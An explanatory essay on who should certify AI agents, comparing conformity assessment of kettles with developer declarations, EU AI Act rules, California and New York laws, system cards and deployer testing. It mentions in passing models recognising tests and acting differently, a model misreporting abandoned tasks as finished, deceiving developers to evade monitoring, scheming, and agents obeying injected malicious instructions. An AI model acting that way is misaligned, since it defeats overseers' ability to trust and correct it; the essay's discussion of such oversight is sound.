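# Who should certify how AI agents behave

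## What it means to certify an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an artificial intelligence model to carry out tasks for someone, not only to answer questions. Agents already book travel, compare prices, negotiate terms and make purchases, as Andrew Shikiar, head of the industry group FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Anyone who gives an agent a credit card wants assurance beforehand that it will do what they meant. Certification provides that assurance formally. An organization examines the agent against stated requirements, then declares in its own name that the agent meets them.

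Makers and buyers of physical goods have long had a vocabulary for this. They call the whole activity conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". (ISO publishes international standards for industry in general, and IEC publishes them for electrical equipment.) The "object" being assessed can be a product, a process, a person or an organization. An electric kettle is a good first example because almost nothing about it is in dispute.

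### From a requirement to a certificate

Assessment starts from a requirement, which is a stated need or expectation. For kettles, the requirements fill a whole standard. The general safety standard for household appliances, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted from the IEC's text in 2024, limits the leakage current of a portable appliance with earthed metal parts to 0.75 milliamperes. It also requires the tester to run a heating appliance at 1.15 times its rated power until it is hot, then measure the current between the supply and the exposed metal with a prescribed circuit. Two laboratories that follow this procedure should get the same result. The requirements also change over time. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), the seventh edition of the standard for appliances that heat liquids, added rules on the strength of kettle handles.

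Somebody then has to find out whether the kettle meets the requirement. Assessors call this step determination, and they have three ways of going about it:

- **Testing** measures a characteristic by a set procedure. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of household and similar electrical appliances* (2009), an older kettle standard, the tester lifts a cordless kettle off its stand 10,000 times with current flowing and 10,000 times without. The tester also disables the safety cut-out and runs the kettle empty on a plywood board. Any flames must stay inside the kettle, and the board must not catch fire.
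- **Inspection** is an examination, sometimes resting on professional judgement. An inspector can simply look at whether the kettle has a visible mark for its maximum fill.
- **An audit** gathers records and other information and weighs them against the requirements. It suits a factory's quality procedures better than it suits a kettle.

To turn a test report into a certificate, someone must review the evidence, decide whether it is sufficient, and issue a statement that the kettle conforms. Issuing that statement is called attestation. ISO/IEC caution that the statement by itself gives no contractual or legal guarantee. A laboratory tests a few kettles from a production run, and the statement's scope includes thousands of untested ones, on the assumption that the factory made them the same way.

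Engineers who work on agents use "attestation" in a different sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for a verifiable claim, for instance about which model version an agent runs or which permissions it holds, that a counterparty can use without taking the issuer's word. This is useful when agents from different companies interact, but proof that an agent runs a particular model version does not show that the version behaves well.

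The statement about untested kettles depends on the factory changing nothing, so many certification programs repeat some of the checks later, which is called surveillance. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes checks on production before goods reach the market from checks on certified products that an assessor takes from the market afterwards. If the product no longer conforms, the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw the statement. Sometimes a defect is found only after people have started using the product. In April 2026 Zwilling recalled two kettle models in Britain because the handles could loosen or break off and spill hot water. The government's notice, *Product Recall* (2026), lists them as failing the country's electrical safety regulations.

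The remaining step is accreditation, an attestation that a laboratory or certifier is itself competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The chain ends with the accreditation bodies, which vouch for their own compliance with the standard that governs them, though Carnahan and Phelps also describe a system in which these bodies assess one another.

Deciding who is qualified to assess is one of the least settled steps in certifying AI. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord under which AI companies are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor and what independence requires, so two companies could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry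 rules, but the objection is fair. A kettle buyer can ask whether the laboratory is accredited for kettle tests, and a buyer of AI agents needs to be able to ask something equivalent.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. A first party provides the object or is the object. A second party has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. For the kettle, these might be the manufacturer, a hotel chain that wants five thousand, and an outside certifier.

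A consultant who works on a manufacturer's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. By the same reasoning, an AI company that pays contractors to attack its model under its direction is carrying out a first-party test, even if the contractors work for an outside firm.

The name for an attestation depends on who makes it. An attestation by the first party, the supplier, is called a declaration, and one by a third party is called a certification. There is no word for an attestation by the second party, the buyer, perhaps because a satisfied buyer usually buys the product without making a formal statement. "Self-certification" is therefore a misnomer. A supplier that "certifies" its own product has issued a supplier's declaration, as *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, an online guide to American practice, explains in a footnote.

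The distinction between certification and declaration matters because a buyer can tell from it whose judgement they are relying on. A declaration can still have value. A manufacturer can base one on tests by an outside laboratory, and it remains a declaration because the manufacturer decided that the evidence was enough. Carnahan and Phelps find that declarations are generally used where a nonconforming product would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties for selling one or workable ways to remove it from the market. American practice is to seek more independent assessment as the perceived risk rises, which adds cost and delay. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, allows both routes.

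Government testers are hard to classify as second or third parties. ISO/IEC give regulators who enforce consumer protection law as an example of a second party, because they represent users. Writers on AI generally treat government as a third party. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for example, names the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, among possible third parties. This looser usage does little harm unless the government is also considering buying the agent. "Third-party assessment" is also a broad term in AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses it for practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify models and systems. These practices can differ a good deal in how deeply the outsider looks and how much assurance the result gives.

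### The four things one could certify

Unlike a kettle, an AI agent is usually made by more than one company. A developer trains the underlying model on very large amounts of data. An integrator builds a product around the model by adding standing instructions, tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and a program that runs the model in a loop. The model receives the goal and the state of the task and proposes an action. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. A deployer then uses the agent in its own operations and gives it access to real mailboxes and money.

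Suppose a developer trains a model, a software firm builds a travel-booking agent on it, and a hospital uses the agent for staff trips. An assessor could certify any of four things.

The first is the model. Every product built on the model could point to the same certificate, but that certificate would not cover the tools or permissions that the software firm and the hospital add. Similarly, Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety.

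An assessor could instead certify the agent product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that the supplier give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the agent will not act above a stated level of autonomy. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) jointly launched a commercial scheme. They present it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines SOC 2, an established type of examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of the agent, which Desai says are repeated every quarter.

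The third object that can be certified is a single deployment, such as a particular version of the travel agent, with particular permissions, at the hospital. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a certificate that ties one version of an agent to the evidence for it and to an "operational envelope". The envelope includes the actions the agent may perform, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must always hold, and the regulations it must follow. Of the four kinds of certificate, this one is the most informative for the hospital but the least useful to anyone else.

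Finally, an assessor can certify an organization's management system, meaning its procedures for governing AI, against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes this from examining whether a particular system stays within its mandate. Certification gives evidence about how a company governs its agents, but a well-run company can still produce a badly designed agent. A buyer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" on an agent's web page should not take it to mean that the agent itself was tested.

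Once the object is fixed, so are the parties:

| Object | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Integrator, and the deployer further down |
| Agent product | Integrator | Deployer |
| One deployment | Deployer | The staff or customers the agent acts for |
| Management system | Whichever company runs it | That company's customers |

The software firm between the developer and the hospital can be either a first or a second party, depending on what it tests. When it tries out the developer's model before building on it, it is a buyer doing second-party work. If it then runs the same tests on its own finished agent, it is doing first-party work as the hospital's supplier. A company that trains a model and also sells an agent built on it is the first party for both, and if its own staff use the agent, it is also the deployer. So a proposal to "let the first party attest"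 is incomplete until someone specifies what that party is attesting to. A developer's declaration about its model and a hospital's declaration about its booking system are both first-party attestations, but the two organizations know very different things.

### What an alignment requirement would have to say

These certificates are meaningless without a requirement to assess against, and nobody has a requirement for agents equivalent to the 0.75 milliampere limit. People usually want to certify alignment, which is the degree to which a model pursues what its developer and users intend, including when it is not being watched. Capability is what the model is able to do. If a capability limit says that an agent must not be able to make payments, an integrator can meet it by leaving out the payment tool. But the hospital's agent has to be able to pay for flights, which means it can also buy the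 wrong ticket. An alignment requirement covers how the agent uses the abilities its users want it to have.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property, agency and investment incentives when people delegate to AI agents, argues that a certifier should ask whether an agent completes its task within authorized limits and leaves a reviewable record, not only whether it can complete the task. These limits are specific to each task. Permission to compare products does not include permission to pay for one, and permission to summarize messages does not include permission to send them. The paper's formal model reduces certification to a threshold on expected risk. That simplification is reasonable in a model, but an assessor would have to measure the risk, and there is no prescribed test for doing so. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that building evaluations that reliably measure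 what assessors want remains "notoriously difficult".

A full alignment requirement would have to cover more than authorized limits. It would have to define whose intentions count and in what order. The hospital wants the cheapest fare, the surgeon wants to arrive before midnight, the software firm may prefer a partner airline, and the developer has its own rules about what the model must refuse. The requirement would also have to cover situations that the instructions don't address, such as whether the agent should buy, wait or ask if the fare jumps by a third between the search and the purchase. And it would need a tolerance for error that distinguishes booking the wrong seat from sending a passport scan to a fraudulent website.

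Kettle standards avoid most of this because one use of a kettle is much like another. The laboratory can perform 10,000 lifts, nearly seven years of use at four lifts a day, in about seventeen hours. An agent's ten-thousandth task, however, may be unlike any before it. A kettle also leaks the same current in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which limits what a test of alignment can establish.

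Under the IEC's safety standard for appliances such as kettles, an appliance that complies with every clause may still fail the standard's safety principles if an examiner finds another feature that makes it less safe. Examiners need this power only in unusual cases. Much of an alignment requirement, however, would probably involve judging whether the agent did what people meant, so it matters more who the judge is.

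That leaves the question of who should make the judgement and sign the statement: the agent's supplier, the organization that deploys it, or an assessor independent of both. The answer may differ with the object being certified, and it depends on what each party can find out and what each has to gain from a favourable result.

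## The case for certification by the developer

Certification by the developer is technically a supplier's declaration. The case for relying on one starts from what the developer knows and can change, and does not depend on the developer being impartial.

A tester given a finished model can see how it behaves on the inputs they think to try. The developer also knows what data went into the model, which behaviour the training rewarded, and what went wrong with earlier versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on such knowledge in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of its main claims is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular processes it used on these models, and an alignment assessment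 of them. An outsider with access to the finished models could redo part of the alignment assessment, but the other grounds depend on records and experiments inside the company.

A developer can also test during training, when a fault is easier to remove. Suppose a model learns to report abandoned tasks as finished. A developer that notices this halfway through training can change what the training rewards. An outside assessor who finds the same fault two weeks before release can only report it to the developer, who still has to fix it.

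Releases also come quickly. Anthropic released version 5.1 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos on 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after version 5 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026) and ten weeks before version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An assessor who needed three months for each version would have reported on versions 5 and 5.1 after Anthropic had already replaced them.

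Certification by the developer also puts liability on the company that can correct the model. The developer makes the statement in its own name, so the law can penalize the developer if the statement is false.

These arguments are strongest for certifying the model rather than a deployed agent, because a developer knows little about the mailboxes that a hospital will connect to its AI travel agent.

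### How the EU AI Act applies the idea

The EU AI Act makes self-assessment the general rule for "high-risk" AI systems outside regulated products. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, which include hiring and policing. Annex I covers systems that are high-risk because they belong to products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The hospital's travel agent would probably fall into neither group, so nobody would have to assess it under these rules. An agent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs would be high-risk. The provider, meaning whoever places the system on the market under its own name, is responsible for the assessment. A software firm that builds the hiring agent on someone else's model is therefore the provider.

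Article 43 determines who does the assessment. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for every Annex III use except biometrics must follow a procedure called internal control. It does not involve a notified body, which is an assessor, usually a private company, that an EU state has designated for this work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, an online copy of the procedure, the provider takes three steps:

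1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI, complies with Article 17 of the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns these into questions, such as whether there is a risk management system and whether the provider used high-quality data for training and testing.
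3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the system after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, much as makers of many electrical goods already do. Annex VI does not prescribe any tests. The provider documents the tests it ran and judges whether they were enough. The requirements do not mention alignment, but a hiring agent that ignored its instructions would have trouble meeting those on accuracy and human oversight.

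Biometric systems are the exception. They include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions. Here the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance once they appear in the EU's Official Journal. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute, may also serve. The provider must use a notified body in any of these cases:

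- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The EU has published the standard with a restriction. The duty then covers only the restricted part.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

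Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (July 2026) described the standards as still to come. If neither standards nor common specifications existed when the rules began to apply, every biometric provider would need a notified body. The hiring agent's provider would still assess itself, but would have to work out what broad legal requirements mean for its product without a standard.

Assessment by a notified body, as set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, is much more thorough than internal control. The provider applies to one body of its choice and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another. The body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the training and testing data where its task requires it. It can require more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied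 with the provider's.

The body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and made a reasoned request. This protects trade secrets, but it would be awkward for an assessor of alignment, who might want to start with the model. The body issues a certificate if the system passes, and otherwise must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The body also carries out periodic audits and decides whether later changes call for a new assessment.

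Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 125*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the legislators' reason for not requiring third-party assessment of every provider. They accept that high-risk systems are complex enough to need an adequate third-party procedure. But they note that professional certifiers' current experience is in product safety and that the risks from AI are different in nature, so they conclude that third-party assessment of systems unrelated to products should stay limited, "at least in an initial phase". This is mainly an argument that third-party assessment isn't ready, and it leaves open whether providers judge themselves well. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body route to other Annex III uses later, after considering how effective internal control has been and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

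Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. An amending law, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. In the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators mention delays both to the standards and to the assessment frameworks that member states were supposed to set up. The dates now in force are:

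| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Provider or notified body, on the conditions above | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product's own safety law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also clarifies that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product has a high-risk AI system as a safety component. Systems on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

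Article 43 covers systems, and a general-purpose model on its own is not a system. Its developer has separate duties under the Act, mainly to document the model and inform the firms that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendments did not defer these duties. Fulfilling them does not lead to an Article 43 declaration, though developers can use a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance.

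The software firm behind the hiring agent must therefore declare the conformity of a product whose most important component it did not make. Under the amended Act, the firm and the model's developer must agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide. The legislators seem to accept that the developer knows things the firm needs, but they still require the firm to sign the declaration.

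### What California and New York require

California and New York make developers publish their own rules and findings and penalize them for false statements, but do not require a formal conformity assessment.

California's SB 53 (AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define dangerous capability thresholds, reduce the risks, and use third parties. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

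When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card, the document developers usually publish to report on a new model. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, whereas Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

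Some reports go to the state instead of the public. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the Office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. One kind of reportable incident is close to an alignment failure: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

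The law defines "catastrophic" as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that sends one traveller's passport scan to a fraudster falls far below that threshold.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The publication duties in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* are almost the same as California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with the state that identifies their owners and contacts. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million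 for each later one, while California's limit is $1 million for every violation.

In both states the developer writes the requirement, assesses its model against it, and makes the statement. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but neither law sets a minimum level of safety that the framework must meet.

### What a system card attests

A system card reports which tests the developer ran on a model, what the results were, and how the developer judges the remaining risk. In September 2026, Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached CB-1, the lower threshold the company had defined for chemical and biological weapons, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, which concerns replacing the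 experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. The company released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as an earlier Fable model.

Outsiders then examined the published evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the determination rested on exercises in which experts and non-experts probed the models, and that the models failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Such exercises take more judgement to interpret than a direct measurement does. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that extra warning levels between the two thresholds would help outsiders to follow such decisions. It also points out that Anthropic applied protections for both thresholds, although it had judged that the model met only the lower one. This helps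 the case for certification by the developer, because the company was more cautious than its own finding required.

System cards also cover alignment. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk "very low", reasoning that a more capable model, Fable 5, had already received that rating and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment to "low". Supporters of self-assessment hope that developers will publish unfavourable changes in their own ratings, as Anthropic did here, though another laboratory would find it hard to reproduce the difference between "low" and "very low".

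Where Anthropic does give numbers, they have no pass mark. Its transparency hub compares Claude models on eight misleading behaviours, and lower scores are better. Anthropic says the scores are most useful for comparing one model with another.

Anthropic's August risk report is broader than a card for a single release. It consists of numbered claims about the company's models and safeguards, including how its staff use the models. One limitation the company lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Claude was one of the reviewers of the risk assessment, although it was also being assessed, and the report includes its review.

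### How developers see outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, argues in its report on third-party assessments that outside assessments complement developers' internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. It sees three functions for outside assessors.

They can confirm the developer's assessment by rerunning its tests, reviewing whether a test measures the danger it is meant to measure, or checking the reasoning from the results to a decision to release. The Forum suggests rerunning tests when a model falls narrowly below a threshold. An uncertain judgement like the one on Mythos 5.1 seems a good candidate. Reruns can expose errors in the original testing or show that small changes in wording alter the result, but they take time and computing power, and a model may not give the same answer twice.

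Outside assessors can also strengthen the evidence by applying their own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. The Forum cites METR, which evaluates whether models can carry out AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming. The Forum would also accept the developer's own staff for some of this work if they were independent enough of the teams that ran the original assessments. The staff's work would still be first-party by ISO/IEC's definition.

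The remaining function is to supply expertise the developer's staff lack, for instance in biosecurity. This is useful, but again it is mostly first-party work.

On all three, the Forum leaves much to the developer, which decides when and how deeply to involve assessors and gives them only the information they need. The Forum's reasons are partly practical. Few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely, and there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so different assessors' results are hard to compare.

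### The maker judges itself

The obvious objection is that a developer with a model ready to sell gains from a favourable finding. It also chooses the tests, interprets ambiguous results and controls the thresholds. Anthropic's August risk report lists updates to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The updates may well be improvements, since a first attempt at such a threshold is unlikely to be right, but a kettle manufacturer cannot revise the leakage limit that its kettles must meet.

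Supporters reply that others can challenge the developer's judgment. Anyone can criticize a system card once the developer publishes it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the newest card topic by topic two days after the models' release and accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about one of the autonomy risks. Employees can object as well. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a violation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A developer that lies can also face a penalty. Supporters can add that an outside assessor would still depend on the developer for access and explanations.

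The $1 million penalty is probably the weakest part of this reply, because it is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it. The EU's AI Office will have more power over companies that build both a model and the system that runs on it. It can charge such a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it delays correcting a breach.

Both state laws also exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, a company might be afraid to publish a judgement that it holds "with some uncertainty". But the exemption means that the penalty deters lies much more than wishful thinking, which is the more likely fault in people who believe in what they have built. The main protection against wishful thinking is for outsiders to check the evidence. MCNAIR's reviewers could do this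 for Mythos 5.1, but only with the evidence that Anthropic had made public.

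## The case for checks by the deploying organization

A system card describes a model before any customer has connected it to other systems. The hospital using the AI travel agent decides which mailboxes the agent can read, how much it may spend without approval, and what it should do for a surgeon who has to arrive before midnight. The same model will behave differently depending on these settings.

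The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's government agency for the digital and media industries (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends mainly on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy depends mainly on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved in its work. The software firm that built the travel agent supplies defaults for all four, but the hospital makes the final decision on most of them.

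The best argument for checks by the deployer is that only the deployer can examine the agent in the setting where it will run. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book surgeons' travel, and the mailbox that holds their requests also holds their home addresses. The developer has never seen this mailbox and cannot test whether the agent would give an address to a hotel that asked for it. The hospital could test this in an afternoon by posing as a hotel and asking for an address.

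A deployer can also act on what it finds. If the agent starts buying the wrong tickets, the hospital can withdraw the agent's permission to make payments the same day, without waiting for a developer to retrain the model. Because the hospital has paid for those tickets, it has less reason than the agent's seller to interpret an ambiguous result in the agent's favor, although the manager who chose the agent may still want it to succeed.

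A hospital has a much stronger case for certifying its own deployment of an AI agent, for which it is strictly speaking the first party, than for certifying the underlying model, which it knows almost nothing about.

### How buyers check suppliers in other trades

The simplest check is an acceptance test. A hotel chain that has ordered five thousand kettles can pull fifty from the shipment, measure their leakage current, and return the whole shipment if too many fail. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* describes a similar practice among manufacturers, who inspect critical components from outside suppliers before building them into their own products.

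Buyers also audit the supplier, by visiting the factory or, for software, sending a questionnaire. These questionnaires often contain hundreds of repetitive questions about data protection, access controls, certifications and risk management. IMDA reports that answering them typically took a large financial institution in Hong Kong more than 100 hours of manual work, until it deployed an AI agent that does the task in 15 minutes. The agent draws on past questionnaires, policy documents and a folder of evidence. The buyer gets answers sooner, but learns only what the supplier's own files contain.

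Contract terms can cover what a test cannot show. The hospital might require the software firm to give notice before changing the model, provide access to the agent's logs, and pay compensation if a promise turns out to be false. IMDA advises deployers to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps.

These methods work when the buyer can state what it wants, when a test predicts how the product will behave later, and when losing the order would hurt the supplier. The hotel chain meets these conditions, while the hospital meets them only partly. The hospital can set a €600 spending limit and check that the agent never exceeds it, but it would struggle to specify good judgement in advance.

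### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. For its hiring agent, though not for its travel agent, the hospital must:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
- assign people to oversee it who have the competence, training, authority and support to do so;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
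- monitor the agent's operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell its workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, and tell applicants that the system is helping to make decisions about them.

If the hospital has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A public authority that deploys a system must also check that it is in the EU's database, and may not use it if it isn't.

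According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers' duties begin on the same dates as the requirements for providers. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on a provider's heavier duties.

Article 26 requires the deployer to supervise the agent more than to assess it. The hospital does not have to test the agent before using it or issue any statement about it, and most of the supervision follows the provider's instructions. Some deployers seem to think they have even less to do. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an IAPP article by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act, describes "that is the vendor's job" as a common misconception about these duties.

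### What recent guidance asks for

Voluntary guidance goes further than the Act on testing. In January 2026, Singapore's government presented IMDA's framework as the first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Organizations do not have to follow it, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

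IMDA's May 2026 version, which draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, recommends testing before deployment whether an agent completes its task accurately, follows procedures and seeks human approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, as well as how it handles errors and unusual cases. Testers should run the tests repeatedly in an environment close to the real one, and examine the whole sequence of steps as well as the final output.

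In one of IMDA's case studies, Google and several Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would. One possible use was helping citizens apply for social assistance, so the testers checked whether the agent left out personal details that the application did not need. In a significant number of cases, it included them. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. In another use, the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when a malicious instruction told it to. A developer could test any model for this second fault, but testing for the first requires knowing which details the form needs.

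City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, worried that its internal agent would leak data between departments. The consultancy Knovel tested the agent with seven user accounts across four areas of the business. For example, testers logged in as someone with access only to property data and steered the conversation over several turns toward a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the agent's answers with those that authorized users received. Knovel had the testing skill, but only City Developments could say who had a right to see which data.

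Testing before deployment leaves some faults undiscovered, so IMDA also recommends releasing agents gradually and monitoring them. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to external tools through the usual protocol. Where people approve an agent's actions, IMDA suggests tracking how often they refuse or change one, because a very low rate may mean they have stopped reading the requests.

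Security agencies are more cautious. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would stop the hospital's AI travel agent from handling passport scans, and therefore from making most international bookings.

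The US government's most specific advice is for developers and evaluators, though it "may also apply to deployers". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends giving agents only the access they need, stating the limits of each task, and building a way to stop an agent quickly. ("Super intelligence" has been the US executive branch's official term for AI since September 2026.) Organizations should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their security frequently. A hospital's IT department would have to set up the travel agent's accounts on the assumption that it will try ways of getting access that nobody mentioned to it.

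NIST, the US standards agency, has not yet set a requirement that deployers can test agents against. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, promises voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols, and security evaluations that could help consumers compare agents. NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described them as future work in October 2026. In November, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users during incidents as still needing clarification.

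### How many deployers test their agents

Surveys suggest that many deployers do not yet follow this guidance. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports on a study of 101 US quality and technology leaders, in which 57% of enterprises ran generative AI in production but just 15% had a purpose-built approach to testing it. Among those running AI in production, 37% had no named function accountable for its quality. QualiZeal, which co-produced the study, sells testing services and so benefits from findings that testing is inadequate.

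In a much larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to gaps in how their organizations approve and control it (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

Plumb (2026) describes a third survey in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*. Of respondents from organizations with autonomous agents, 56% said they let automated evaluations alone approve some changes to live systems, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. The drop may partly reflect differences in who answered, but if it is real, deployers are becoming less willing to rely on automated tests without human review.

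These figures make it hard to believe that most deployers could already certify an agent, though none of them measures the share of deployers that test an agent before use.

### The government as a buyer

A national government has more bargaining power than any hospital, and the United States has used it on software suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and got into several federal agencies. An executive order followed in May 2021. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and management, told agencies to get software producers to attest that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) and MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* cover this history.

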